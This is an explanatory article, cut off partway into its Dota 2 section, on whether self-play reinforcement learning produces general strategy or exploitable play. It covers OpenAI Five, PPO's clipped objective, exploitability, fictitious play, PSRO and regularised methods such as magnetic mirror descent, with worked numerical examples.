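# Does model-free reinforcement learning produce general strategic skill or narrow, exploitable play in complex games?

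## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for its actions and shifting its behaviour toward those that brought more reward than expected. Researchers have long tested such programs on games because games have fixed rules, a clear score and as many practice rounds as a computer can run. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. It lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between people and programs. Later programs beat leading humans at Dota 2, Generals.io and other games in which all players move at once and much of the map stays hidden.

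Researchers disagree about what these programs have learned. They may have learned general strategic skill, which is the ability to choose long-range plans and change them when the opponent or the situation changes. Or they may have learned a narrow way of winning that works against the opponents they trained with but fails against an unfamiliar opponent or when a rule changes.

The disagreement developed in the summer of 2018. On 25 June OpenAI (2018) announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had started to beat amateur teams at Dota 2. In this game two teams of five players fight over a map for about 45 minutes, each controlling one character, called a "hero". OpenAI concluded, contrary to its own researchers' expectations, that reinforcement learning "can yield long-term planning" without fundamental advances. Its evidence was that the bots made sacrifices that benefited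 them only later. For instance, they gave up their own safer side of the map to contest the enemy's, and passed up gold to group together and attack towers.

Alex Irpan, who writes about reinforcement learning, guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that the technique could handle the fine control of a single character and that large-scale decisions would be the hard part. After the June announcement a year later, Irpan (2018) was most surprised that a standard algorithm had worked in games this long.

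Rohin Shah covered the result in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018). In the comments a reader, Raemon, asked whether the people who had expected long-term planning to need cleverer algorithms had simply been wrong. Shah's reply offered several rival explanations, all labelled as speculation:

- Dota may have only a small number of realistic strategies. "Small" here is relative to an enormous training budget, so the bots could have learned thousands of them one by one, by brute force and memorisation.
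- The networks may have learned to reason symbolically or logically. Shah would not have bet on it.
- The bots may win by micromanagement, the fast and exact control of units. On this account they know enough strategy to avoid being outclassed while remaining "decidedly subhuman at long term planning".

Shah did not choose between them. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018), a blog post from the following month, leaned toward a mixture of memorisation and micromanagement, reasoning that a player with good enough fine control may need to recognise and answer only a few dozen tactical and strategic patterns. The post also argued that OpenAI Five could follow complex plans but that the training process had done the planning, much as evolution gives an animal behaviour that the animal does not understand. It therefore predicted that, even if the bots beat professionals, somebody would find a strange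 strategy that beat them once the public could play against them.

That August the bots lost two games to professional players at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's account (2018) attributed one of the losses to "high-level strategic pushes by human players". Mike Cook, a games researcher quoted by TechRadar (2018), thought the bots were very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions. These observations fit Shah's micromanagement explanation well, but they also fit others. OpenAI had removed an important restriction on the game only days earlier, and it blamed the losses on too little training, remaining bugs and leftover scripted behaviour. Two losses were not enough to show whether the policy was unable to plan or had not finished learning. Two wins would not have been enough either, and explaining why requires some terms.

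### Policies, rewards and models

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that maps a player's observations $s$ to a probability for each available action $a$. In all the cases here, the policy is a neural network. When the game hides information, $s$ includes only what the player has observed so far, which may be quite different from the true state of the board.

The *reward* $r_t$ is the number the learner receives at step $t$. It can be sparse: for Generals.io, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, gave +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. It can also be dense, as in OpenAI Five's training, where designers added rewards for gold, kills and similar signs of progress. The learner maximises the expected *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

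$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to immediate ones. OpenAI raised it during training until a reward five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one, a half-life of five minutes. According to OpenAI, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced the same algorithm was half a second. This difference explains some of the surprise in 2018.

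The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return a policy can expect from situation $s$ onward. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss −1, with no discounting. A Generals.io player with a 55% chance of winning then has a value of 0.10. If a well-timed attack raises that chance to 65%, the value rises to 0.30. The attack has an advantage of 0.20, although the game is far from over and the player has received no reward.

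*Model-based* learning uses a model of the game, a function that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action. A program can use the model to simulate moves without making them. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, used the rules of Go to search through possible continuations before every move. In *model-free* learning, the learner plays, observes the reward, and adjusts its policy without using a model. Shah explained to Raemon that OpenAI Five could not simulate how a game would go, so each action came directly from its network.

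A model-free learner still needs a simulator to practise in, usually a very fast one, but it never uses the simulator to check what would have happened after a different move. The term "model-free" describes this procedure and leaves open what happens inside the network. A large enough network might learn to do something like look-ahead internally, which is what Shah's suggestion of learned reasoning amounts to. So we can't tell whether a program plans just from knowing that it is model-free.

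### Self-play

A learner needs opponents, and human experts are too few and too slow. In *self-play* the opponents are current or earlier copies of the learner. When the two sides have symmetrical roles, one network can control both, with its input rearranged to show the board from the point of view of the side it is playing. The main attraction of self-play is that the training data improve as the player does. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) contrasts this with learning from a fixed dataset, where the system can be only as good as the data.

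Straka and colleagues describe most large game-playing projects as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop determines which opponents are in the pool. In the simplest form of self-play, the pool contains only the current policy. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself. *League training*, which DeepMind used for StarCraft II, uses a population of opponents, some of which train only to beat the main players.

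A self-play learner trains only against copies of itself. This is the method's attraction but also its weakness, because the people or programs the learner faces after training may behave very differently, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) stress in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. In games with hidden information, self-play can also cycle, with each new policy beating the last but losing to an older one.

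### One update of Proximal Policy Optimization

OpenAI Five and the Generals.io program both learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is a *policy gradient* method. Such methods adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ directly, making an action more probable where its estimated advantage was positive and less probable where it was negative.

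First, many copies of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, play the game in parallel for a fixed number of steps and record every situation, action and reward.

Next, the algorithm estimates the advantage of each recorded action. It starts from the one-step surprise,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when things turned out better than the value function predicted. It then adds the surprises of later steps, with shrinking weights, to give an estimate $\hat{A}_t$. The value function is itself a learned network, so these estimates contain errors, and the errors are worst in situations the learner has rarely met.

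Then the algorithm changes the policy. For each recorded action it computes the ratio between the new and the old probability,

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and it adjusts $\theta$ to increase the clipped objective

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

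The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest endpoint. With a typical setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If an action had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2, the objective rises from 2.0 to 2.4 as the probability rises to 0.12. Beyond 0.12, the clipped term stays at 2.4 and the minimum selects it, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage is instead −2, and updates for other situations have raised the probability to 0.15, the unclipped term is −3.0 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum selects −3.0, so the gradient still acts to lower the probability. The gradient formula in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a sample still changes the policy if its ratio is inside the band, or if the ratio has moved in the direction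 opposite to the sign of the advantage. The objective is pessimistic because it caps the gains from large changes but counts the losses in full.

The algorithm makes several passes over the same batch, discards it, adopts the new policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and starts again. Clipping makes the repeated passes safe. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gave an average score of 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, because the policy ended up far worse than random on one task.

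The full objective also includes an error term that trains the value function and an *entropy bonus* that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. In self-play, the bonus encourages exploration, and Straka and colleagues also use it to stop the policy from collapsing early onto narrow strategies. Because the learner is its own opponent, a narrower policy also means a narrower range of play to train against. The entropy bonus is a simple case of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a policy random enough, or close enough to some reference policy, to stop it from cycling.

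The PPO update contains no explicit notion of strategy. It makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected against the opponents in the batch, whether those actions belong to a ten-minute plan or are a single well-timed stun. It doesn't directly train the agent for situations those opponents never bring about. Competence in those situations has to come from the network's ability to generalise, which needs to be tested by experiment.

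### Best responses and exploitability

Game theory has an exact way to ask how badly a policy could lose. Take a game with two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss, a *two-player zero-sum game*. Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's expected score, so that player 2 expects $-J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. A *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. For player 2, facing $\pi_1$, that means

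$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2').$$

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$J(\pi_1', \pi_2^*) \le J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le J(\pi_1^*, \pi_2') \quad \text{for all } \pi_1', \pi_2'.$$

The score in the middle, $v^*$, is the value of the game, the result of perfect play by both sides. *Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies falls short of that standard. Player 1's policy concedes $v^* - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')$ to a best response, and player 2's concedes $\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - v^*$. In the average of the two the unknown $v^*$ cancels, which leaves the formula that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*:

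$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021) calls playing such a policy "perfect defence", because no opponent can expect to do better than break even when averaged over both seats. A policy can be useful without reaching zero, and Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

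Rock-paper-scissors shows how little of this is visible in ordinary results. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and consider a policy that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a uniformly random opponent all three of its moves have an expected score of zero, so it breaks even. Against the three constant opponents it expects:

| Opponent always plays | Rock (50%) | Paper (25%) | Scissors (25%) | Expected score |
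|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and the policy's exploitability is 0.25 per game. A million games against the random opponent would never reveal this weakness. The policy would look strong on a ladder full of people who favour scissors.

A policy can beat every opponent it meets and still be as exploitable as the game allows. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that always plays rock wins every game on a ladder where everyone else plays scissors, yet its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. The uniformly random policy cannot be exploited, but it would rank lower on that ladder, with an average score of zero. Ratings such as Elo summarise results against the opponents a policy has played, so they place no upper limit on how much a different opponent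 could win against it.

Real learners show the same gap. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a small model-free policy on Leduc poker, a miniature game in which a computer can calculate the exact best response. They had no reason to expect the policy to play well. A near-equilibrium opponent beat it by 0.72 per game, but a best response would have won about 2.39, slightly more than it could win from a player who acts at random. The near-equilibrium opponent won only 30% of the possible amount because an equilibrium policy is designed to limit its own losses rather than exploit an opponent's weaknesses. So even a match against a near-equilibrium opponent can badly understate how exploitable a policy is.

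Nobody can calculate the best response in a large game. Go has around $10^{170}$ decision points, and an exact calculation has to visit all of them. Researchers instead freeze the policy under test, which makes it part of the environment, and train a second agent, called an *exploiter*, only to beat it. The exploiter's gain is a lower bound on what a best response would gain. For example, against the rock-heavy policy, an exploiter that settled on an even mixture of rock and paper would win 0.125 per game, half of what the best response wins, and one that settled on rock alone would win nothing.

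The estimate can be far too low. In a simplified form of two-player Texas hold 'em, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter won only 69% of the maximum possible against an opponent that always calls. In chess, they tested it on a program modelled on AlphaZero, which adds test-time search to a trained network. The exploiter learned to beat a version from early in training but failed against later ones. The researchers suspected that it never won a game against them by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Although a successful exploiter proves that a weakness exists, a failed one shows only that this method did not find any with this budget.

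In chess, exploitability alone does not distinguish a strong program that loses to one ingenious line from a program that resigns on its first move, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues propose looking at how much training an exploiter needs. The exploiter's method also matters, because beating a policy through better play is different from steering it into a position that it misjudges.

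### Partners and third parties

All these guarantees require two players with opposed interests. In that setting equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so a policy from one equilibrium does equally well against a policy from any other. This no longer holds when the players are partners. In MacQueen and Wright's simplest example, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One self-play run may settle on *a* and another on *b*. Each resulting policy then scores 1 with a copy of itself, but the two score 0 when paired with each other.

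With three players, a Nash equilibrium does not protect a player against opponents who change policy together, because it rules out only gains from changing alone. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. If players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, all three score zero. Neither attacker gains by switching alone to player 0, because it loses as much to the rival still attacking it as it wins from player 0. If both switch together, each gains $\beta$ and player 0 loses $2\beta$, even though player 0 followed an equilibrium policy throughout.

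Requiring the scores to sum to zero does not restore the guarantee. As *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out, any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a dummy player whose score is minus the total of the other two players' scores.

Self-play can still succeed without the guarantee. A program that combined it with search has beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, and MacQueen and Wright suggest this worked because the part of the game that self-play reaches may approximately break down into separate two-player games. The distinction between two-player zero-sum games and other games still matters for interpreting the evidence. Go, Stratego and one-on-one StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games. Dota 2 is too if each team counts as a single player, but not when a human controls one of the five heroes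 on the AI's team.

### Mechanical skill and strategic competence

Low exploitability does not show whether a policy wins through mechanical skill, strategic competence or both. *Mechanical skill* is speed, precision and coordination in carrying out actions. *Strategic competence* is choosing long-range plans well and adapting them to the opponent and the situation. Real-time games reward both, and computers have obvious advantages in mechanical skill.

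Canaan and colleagues sort such advantages into several kinds. Some concern input. A person playing Dota has to click on a unit to read its attack value, while OpenAI Five received these figures for every visible unit at once. Others concern output. OpenAI put the bots' average reaction time at 80 milliseconds, faster than a human's, and the bots could specify a target exactly without moving a mouse. Canaan and colleagues also list practice time, knowledge, computing power and freedom from nerves, but between human players those usually count as part of being good at the game. In board games the input and output advantages hardly matter, because physically moving the pieces isn't considered part of playing strength.

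Mechanical advantages can look like strategic skill. Blitz, a professional commentator, found the bots' teamwork overwhelming and compared them to five selfless players. Irpan pointed out that each network received detailed data on every unit its teammates could see, so it could infer what they had just done from changes in position and mana, the resource that spells consume. This makes the bots' close cooperation less surprising. Canaan and colleagues report a related warning from Mike Cook that excellence in one part of the game, such as fights between whole teams, can create an illusion of wider competence.

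The two kinds of skill are hard to distinguish in a single match, because a good strategist takes its own abilities into account. For a player with very fast reactions, forcing early fights may be the right plan. Constant aggression therefore shows only that a policy hasn't needed subtler plans, not that it lacks them. Slowing the program down, or testing it in a game where speed matters less, gives better evidence. In the browser version of Generals.io, each player makes at most one move per half-second turn, which leaves much less room for superhuman speed than Dota does.

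### Three tests

The same three tests apply to every case. The first is *transfer*, which is performance under opponents, partners, rules or maps that were absent from training. Canaan and colleagues warn that most programs cannot adapt in this way, although people tend to expect the best Go player in the world to manage on a board of another size. Retraining a program for the new conditions does not count as transfer, because it tests the learning method rather than the flexibility of the existing policy.

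The second test is *exploitability*. Researchers can calculate it exactly in small games, but in large ones they estimate a lower bound, using trained exploiters or crowds of people looking for a trick. Human champions can also be exploited. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* suggests that people would fail on inputs optimised to fool them, if anyone could generate such inputs. A single exploit therefore matters less than how easy it was to find, how ordinary the triggering play was, and whether the policy still failed after further training.

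The *source of the wins* is the third: whether victories survive when the program loses its advantages in speed, precision and information.

Shah's explanations imply different results. If a policy has memorised many strategies, it should play well until an opponent or a rule change creates a situation those strategies don't cover, and then fail abruptly. If it wins by micromanagement, its results should drop as soon as it has to act at human speed. A policy that has learned to reason should handle both kinds of change with a moderate drop in performance. A policy that has memorised a very large number of strategies might do the same, and beyond a certain point only examining the network's internal workings could distinguish the two.

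## Small games where exploitability can be calculated exactly

Trained exploiters can miss weaknesses, but in a small enough game a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. Small games are therefore useful for testing whether self-play leads to sound play or only to beating the learner's latest copies. For about a decade, most researchers expected ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO to fail this test in games with hidden information.

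### Two learners circling an equilibrium

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If player 1 shows heads with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$, player 1's expected score is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0.5$.

Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed players who keep nudging their own probabilities in whichever direction raises their own expected score. In matching pennies, with step size $\eta$, their rule becomes

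$$x \leftarrow x + \eta(4y - 2), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta(2 - 4x),$$

with both players updating at once.

Let $\eta = 0.1$, and suppose player 1 starts by playing heads slightly too often, at $x = 0.60$, while player 2 plays heads and tails equally often, at $y = 0.50$. Player 1 has no reason to change, but player 2 gains by playing tails more often, so $y$ falls to 0.46. Player 1 now also gains by playing more tails, so $x$ falls to 0.584 while $y$ falls to 0.42. By the fourth update $x$ is nearly back at 0.5, but player 2 now plays tails so often that $x$ keeps falling past 0.5.

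| Updates | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.366 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.320 | 0.482 | 0.198 |
| 12 | 0.464 | 0.741 | 0.277 |
| 16 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.385 |

After 16 updates, the two players' strategies have circled the equilibrium almost once and the pair's exploitability has nearly quadrupled, even though no update looked wrong against the opponent the player had just faced.

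Smaller steps only slow the drift. *Agentic Markets* (2025) plots the same outward spiral with a step of 0.05. Singh and colleagues show that with infinitely small steps the players trace a circle forever. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) reports that the cycling also persists with softmax policies, which neural networks usually use to express probabilities.

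### Averaging over past policies

Singh and colleagues proved that the players' average payoffs in matching pennies approach the equilibrium payoff even when their policies never settle. Errors on opposite sides of the circle largely cancel, so the average of the first 16 policies in the example above is $x = 0.490$, $y = 0.535$, with an exploitability of only 0.045.

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses this average. In every round, each player finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies and adds that response to its own past policies. Any single best response may be as exploitable as "always heads", but in two-player zero-sum games the average approaches an equilibrium. To play the average, a program draws one of its past policies at random before the game and follows it to the end.

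Storing every past policy is awkward when the policies are neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) replaced the stored policies with a second network and called the method Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP). The first network learns by reinforcement which actions score best against the other players, and so approximates a best response. The second learns to imitate the first network's past choices, using a memory that is equally likely to keep old and new ones. During training the agent follows the imitating network in 90% of its games and the best response in the rest.

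The imitation has to weight each old policy by how often it reaches a given situation. Suppose one old policy always reaches a certain poker situation and bets there, while another reaches it in a quarter of its games and never bets there. The average policy should bet there 80% of the time, since $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, rather than 50%. The memory produces this weighting automatically because it holds four times as many examples of this situation from the first policy.

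NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, the six-card miniature game from the previous section. Heinrich and Silver also ran Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest-valued one, in plain self-play. It stayed highly exploitable, which was unavoidable because DQN settles on one action per situation and poker requires bluffing at random. But the average of its past policies did not approach an equilibrium either, which Heinrich and Silver attributed to the narrow range of situations it encountered in self-play.

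This looked like good evidence that standard reinforcement learning fails when information is hidden. It was weaker evidence against PPO, which had not yet been invented and learns randomised policies.

### Growing a population of best responses

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, however weak it was. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the weights more carefully. Their method, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), starts with a random policy and repeats the same cycle:

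1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average scores in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which a "move" is the choice of a whole policy, and compute a good mixture for it.
3. Train a new policy as a best response to that mixture, and add it to the population.

The method is the older double oracle algorithm if the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, and fictitious play if the mixture weights all earlier policies equally. League training in StarCraft II belongs to the same family.

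A weakness of the double-oracle version is that adding a policy may not make the resulting strategy less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy table is then to play paper every time, which is as exploitable as always playing rock. Exploitability falls from 1 to 0 only when scissors is added and the mixture becomes uniform. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the population has to include every strategy in the game. They also found that NFSP finished less exploitable than PSRO in Leduc poker, and suggested that this was because NFSP can randomise separately at each late decision, while PSRO randomises only once, when it picks a policy for the whole game.

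A third family, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), tracks regret at each decision, which is the amount by which each action would have beaten the policy's actual play, and shifts probability toward actions with high regret. It doesn't need best responses, and its average policy also converges. CFR is the standard way to solve small games exactly, but its basic form traverses the whole game tree. Versions that learn from sampled games have to correct for how rarely they sample each line of play, which makes the training signal very noisy.

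### Regularisation

Averages and populations leave the cycling in place and extract something useful from it. Regularisation tries to stop the cycling itself, so that the latest policy is the one to use. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied an algorithm of this kind called *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD). Its update is

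$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_t(a)] - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The first term favours actions that score well. The second pulls the policy toward a fixed "magnet" policy $\rho$ with strength $\alpha$. The third limits how much the policy changes in one update. If the magnet is the uniformly random policy, the second term amounts to an entropy bonus.

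With two actions and a uniform magnet, the update reduces to a rule for the log-odds $\ell = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$:

$$\ell \leftarrow \frac{\ell + \eta\,(Q_{\text{heads}} - Q_{\text{tails}})}{1 + \alpha\eta}.$$

The numerator is the ordinary learning step, and the denominator shrinks the result toward 50:50. With $\eta = 0.4$, the players move as far per update near the equilibrium as before. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the same starting point, player 1 moves from 0.60 to 0.584 in the first update, even though player 2 is still unpredictable and player 1 gains nothing by changing. Circling still pushes the pair outward by about 8% per update, but dividing by 1.2 more than offsets this. At the checkpoints in the table, exploitability falls from 0.100 to 0.069, 0.047, 0.032 and 0.021.

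MMD reaches the exact equilibrium of matching pennies because that equilibrium happens to coincide with the magnet. If one action is always worth 1 and another always 0, perfect play always takes the first, but MMD with $\alpha = 0.5$ reliably converges to a policy that takes it only 88% of the time, since $e^{2}/(e^{2}+1) \approx 0.88$. To remove this error, Sokota and colleagues either reduce $\alpha$ gradually or let the magnet trail behind the current policy. Both variants performed about as well as basic CFR in small games. The paper's convergence proof does not cover the version that updates each decision separately, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so the evidence for that version is only experimental. Two strong Stratego programs, DeepNash and Ataraxos, rely on regularisation of this general kind.

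### Rudolph and colleagues' comparison

PPO's reward objective, entropy bonus and clipping correspond to the three terms of MMD, so it was odd that MMD worked while PPO had a reputation for failing. In Sokota and colleagues' own experiments on two larger games, PPO did not reliably become harder to exploit with more training. But they had tuned MMD's settings and left PPO on the defaults of the RLlib software library, which set the entropy bonus to zero. The experiments may have measured the effect of regularisation more than the difference between MMD and PPO.

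In work presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026, Rudolph and colleagues, including Sokota, tested the hypothesis that well-tuned policy gradient methods do at least as well as methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. Sokota said in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that the field had "pretty much taken for granted" the opposite, partly because nobody had done the engineering needed to check.

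They used Liar's Dice and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, for five games in total. In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other's claim. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex are played on nine cells, and neither player sees the other's pieces. In Hex, one player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. A player who tries an occupied cell moves again under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

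| Game | Game states | Information states | Player 1's score under perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far. Leduc poker, which most earlier papers relied on, has 936 of them.

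To calculate exploitability, the program freezes the policy and works out what each possible sequence of the opponent's moves would earn against it, averaged over everything the opponent cannot see. It then works backwards from the end of the game and picks the most profitable action at each information state. The best response can use the frozen policy's probabilities but not its hidden pieces, so it must make the same choice on all boards that look identical to the opponent. The program repeats this for the other seat and averages the two results. The usual software library ran out of memory on all five games. Rudolph and colleagues' version stores policies in a form about 1,000 times more compact than the game tree, generates payoffs only when needed, and takes about a minute.

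The study compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD. The others were NFSP, PSRO, the CFR-based ESCHER, and R-NaD, the regularised algorithm behind DeepNash. Every algorithm got the same network size, 50 combinations of settings per game, three runs per combination and 10 million steps per run, for 5,250 tuning runs in total. The study then reran each of the best five combinations for each algorithm and game ten times from fresh starting points, so that lucky tuning runs would not count, which added 1,750 runs.

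PPO, PPG and MMD performed about equally well and did best overall. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. Rudolph and colleagues report most of these results as distributions over runs, but they give figures for PSRO's tuning runs. In Abrupt Dark Hex, the best tenth of PSRO's settings reached an exploitability of about 0.75, and the median was 1, the worst possible score. Training each new PSRO policy about 20 times longer gave worse results, perhaps because fewer policies then fit into the 10 million steps.

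PSRO found an equilibrium in some runs of ordinary Dark Hex. In that game the first player has a winning strategy that involves no randomness, so a single good policy is enough. After 512 rounds, an exact version of fictitious play had also practically solved Dark Hex, but its exploitability in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was still 0.29, compared with 0.0004 for a modern form of CFR.

Tuning mattered a great deal, and the entropy bonus was among the most important settings. The generic methods did best on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with one of these defaults would reasonably have concluded that PPO does not work in games with hidden information.

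### How far the result reaches

The comparison may have favoured the policy gradient methods. Rudolph and colleagues centred their search for those methods' settings on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, taken from Sokota and colleagues' earlier work on two of the same games, whereas many of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc poker. They concede that better settings for the rival methods may lie outside the range they searched. They also tested only one version of each rival, four of the five games are closely related, and early experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The study therefore doesn't establish that PPO is the best method for such games, but a few hundred well-documented successes are enough to undermine the older and stronger belief that PPO cannot work in them.

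All of the learned policies fell short of perfect play. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD against the earlier results, trained exploiters won an average of about 0.14 per game against it in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means the exploiter wins 60% of its games across both seats, and a true best response would do at least as well. The best exact solvers reduced exploitability to 0.001 or below in both games, but they need the full rules and a pass over every information state.

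The small size of these games also limits what the results show. A network that trains for 10 million steps on a nine-cell board can meet the important situations repeatedly, which it cannot do in Dota 2 or Go. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in a large game depends on playing well in situations the learner has never visited, and their benchmark goes only a step further in that direction than Leduc poker. Their results do show that self-play with a policy gradient, if regularised strongly enough, has no built-in tendency to end up as exploitable as in the matching pennies example. If a large system trained this way is badly exploitable, hidden information alone is not enough to explain it.

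Results from these games provide little evidence on the other two tests. Speed does not matter in them, so the policies do not depend on mechanical skill, but a nine-cell board leaves little room for long-range plans. Exploitability measures how a policy does against the opponent that best exploits it, under the rules used in training. It does not measure how the policy would do under other rules or how much it would win against weaker opponents. Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO won more than NFSP against a fixed set of Leduc poker bots, even though PSRO was more exploitable.

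The same paper also measures transfer directly. Pairs of agents learned to play laser tag, and the researchers then matched each agent with one from a separate run of the same training. The combined score fell by 34% on a small map and 72% on the largest. With a faster, approximate form of PSRO, the losses were 5.5% and 15%. Training against a population therefore made agents less dependent on the ones they trained with, a benefit that an exploitability ranking would not measure.

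In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an adversary to delete some of a self-play agent's legal moves in variants of Leduc poker. Its deletions did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as random ones. This test differs from exploitability, which is measured against the opponent that does best against the agent in the unchanged game. An equilibrium policy for the full game has no guarantee once some of its moves are removed.

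## Dota 2: how OpenAI Five was trained and what it won by

Dota 2 allows long-range plans that are impossible on a nine-cell board. Two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, connected by three paths called lanes. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, usually after destroying towers and barracks along the way. Heroes become much stronger during the game as they earn gold and experience. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

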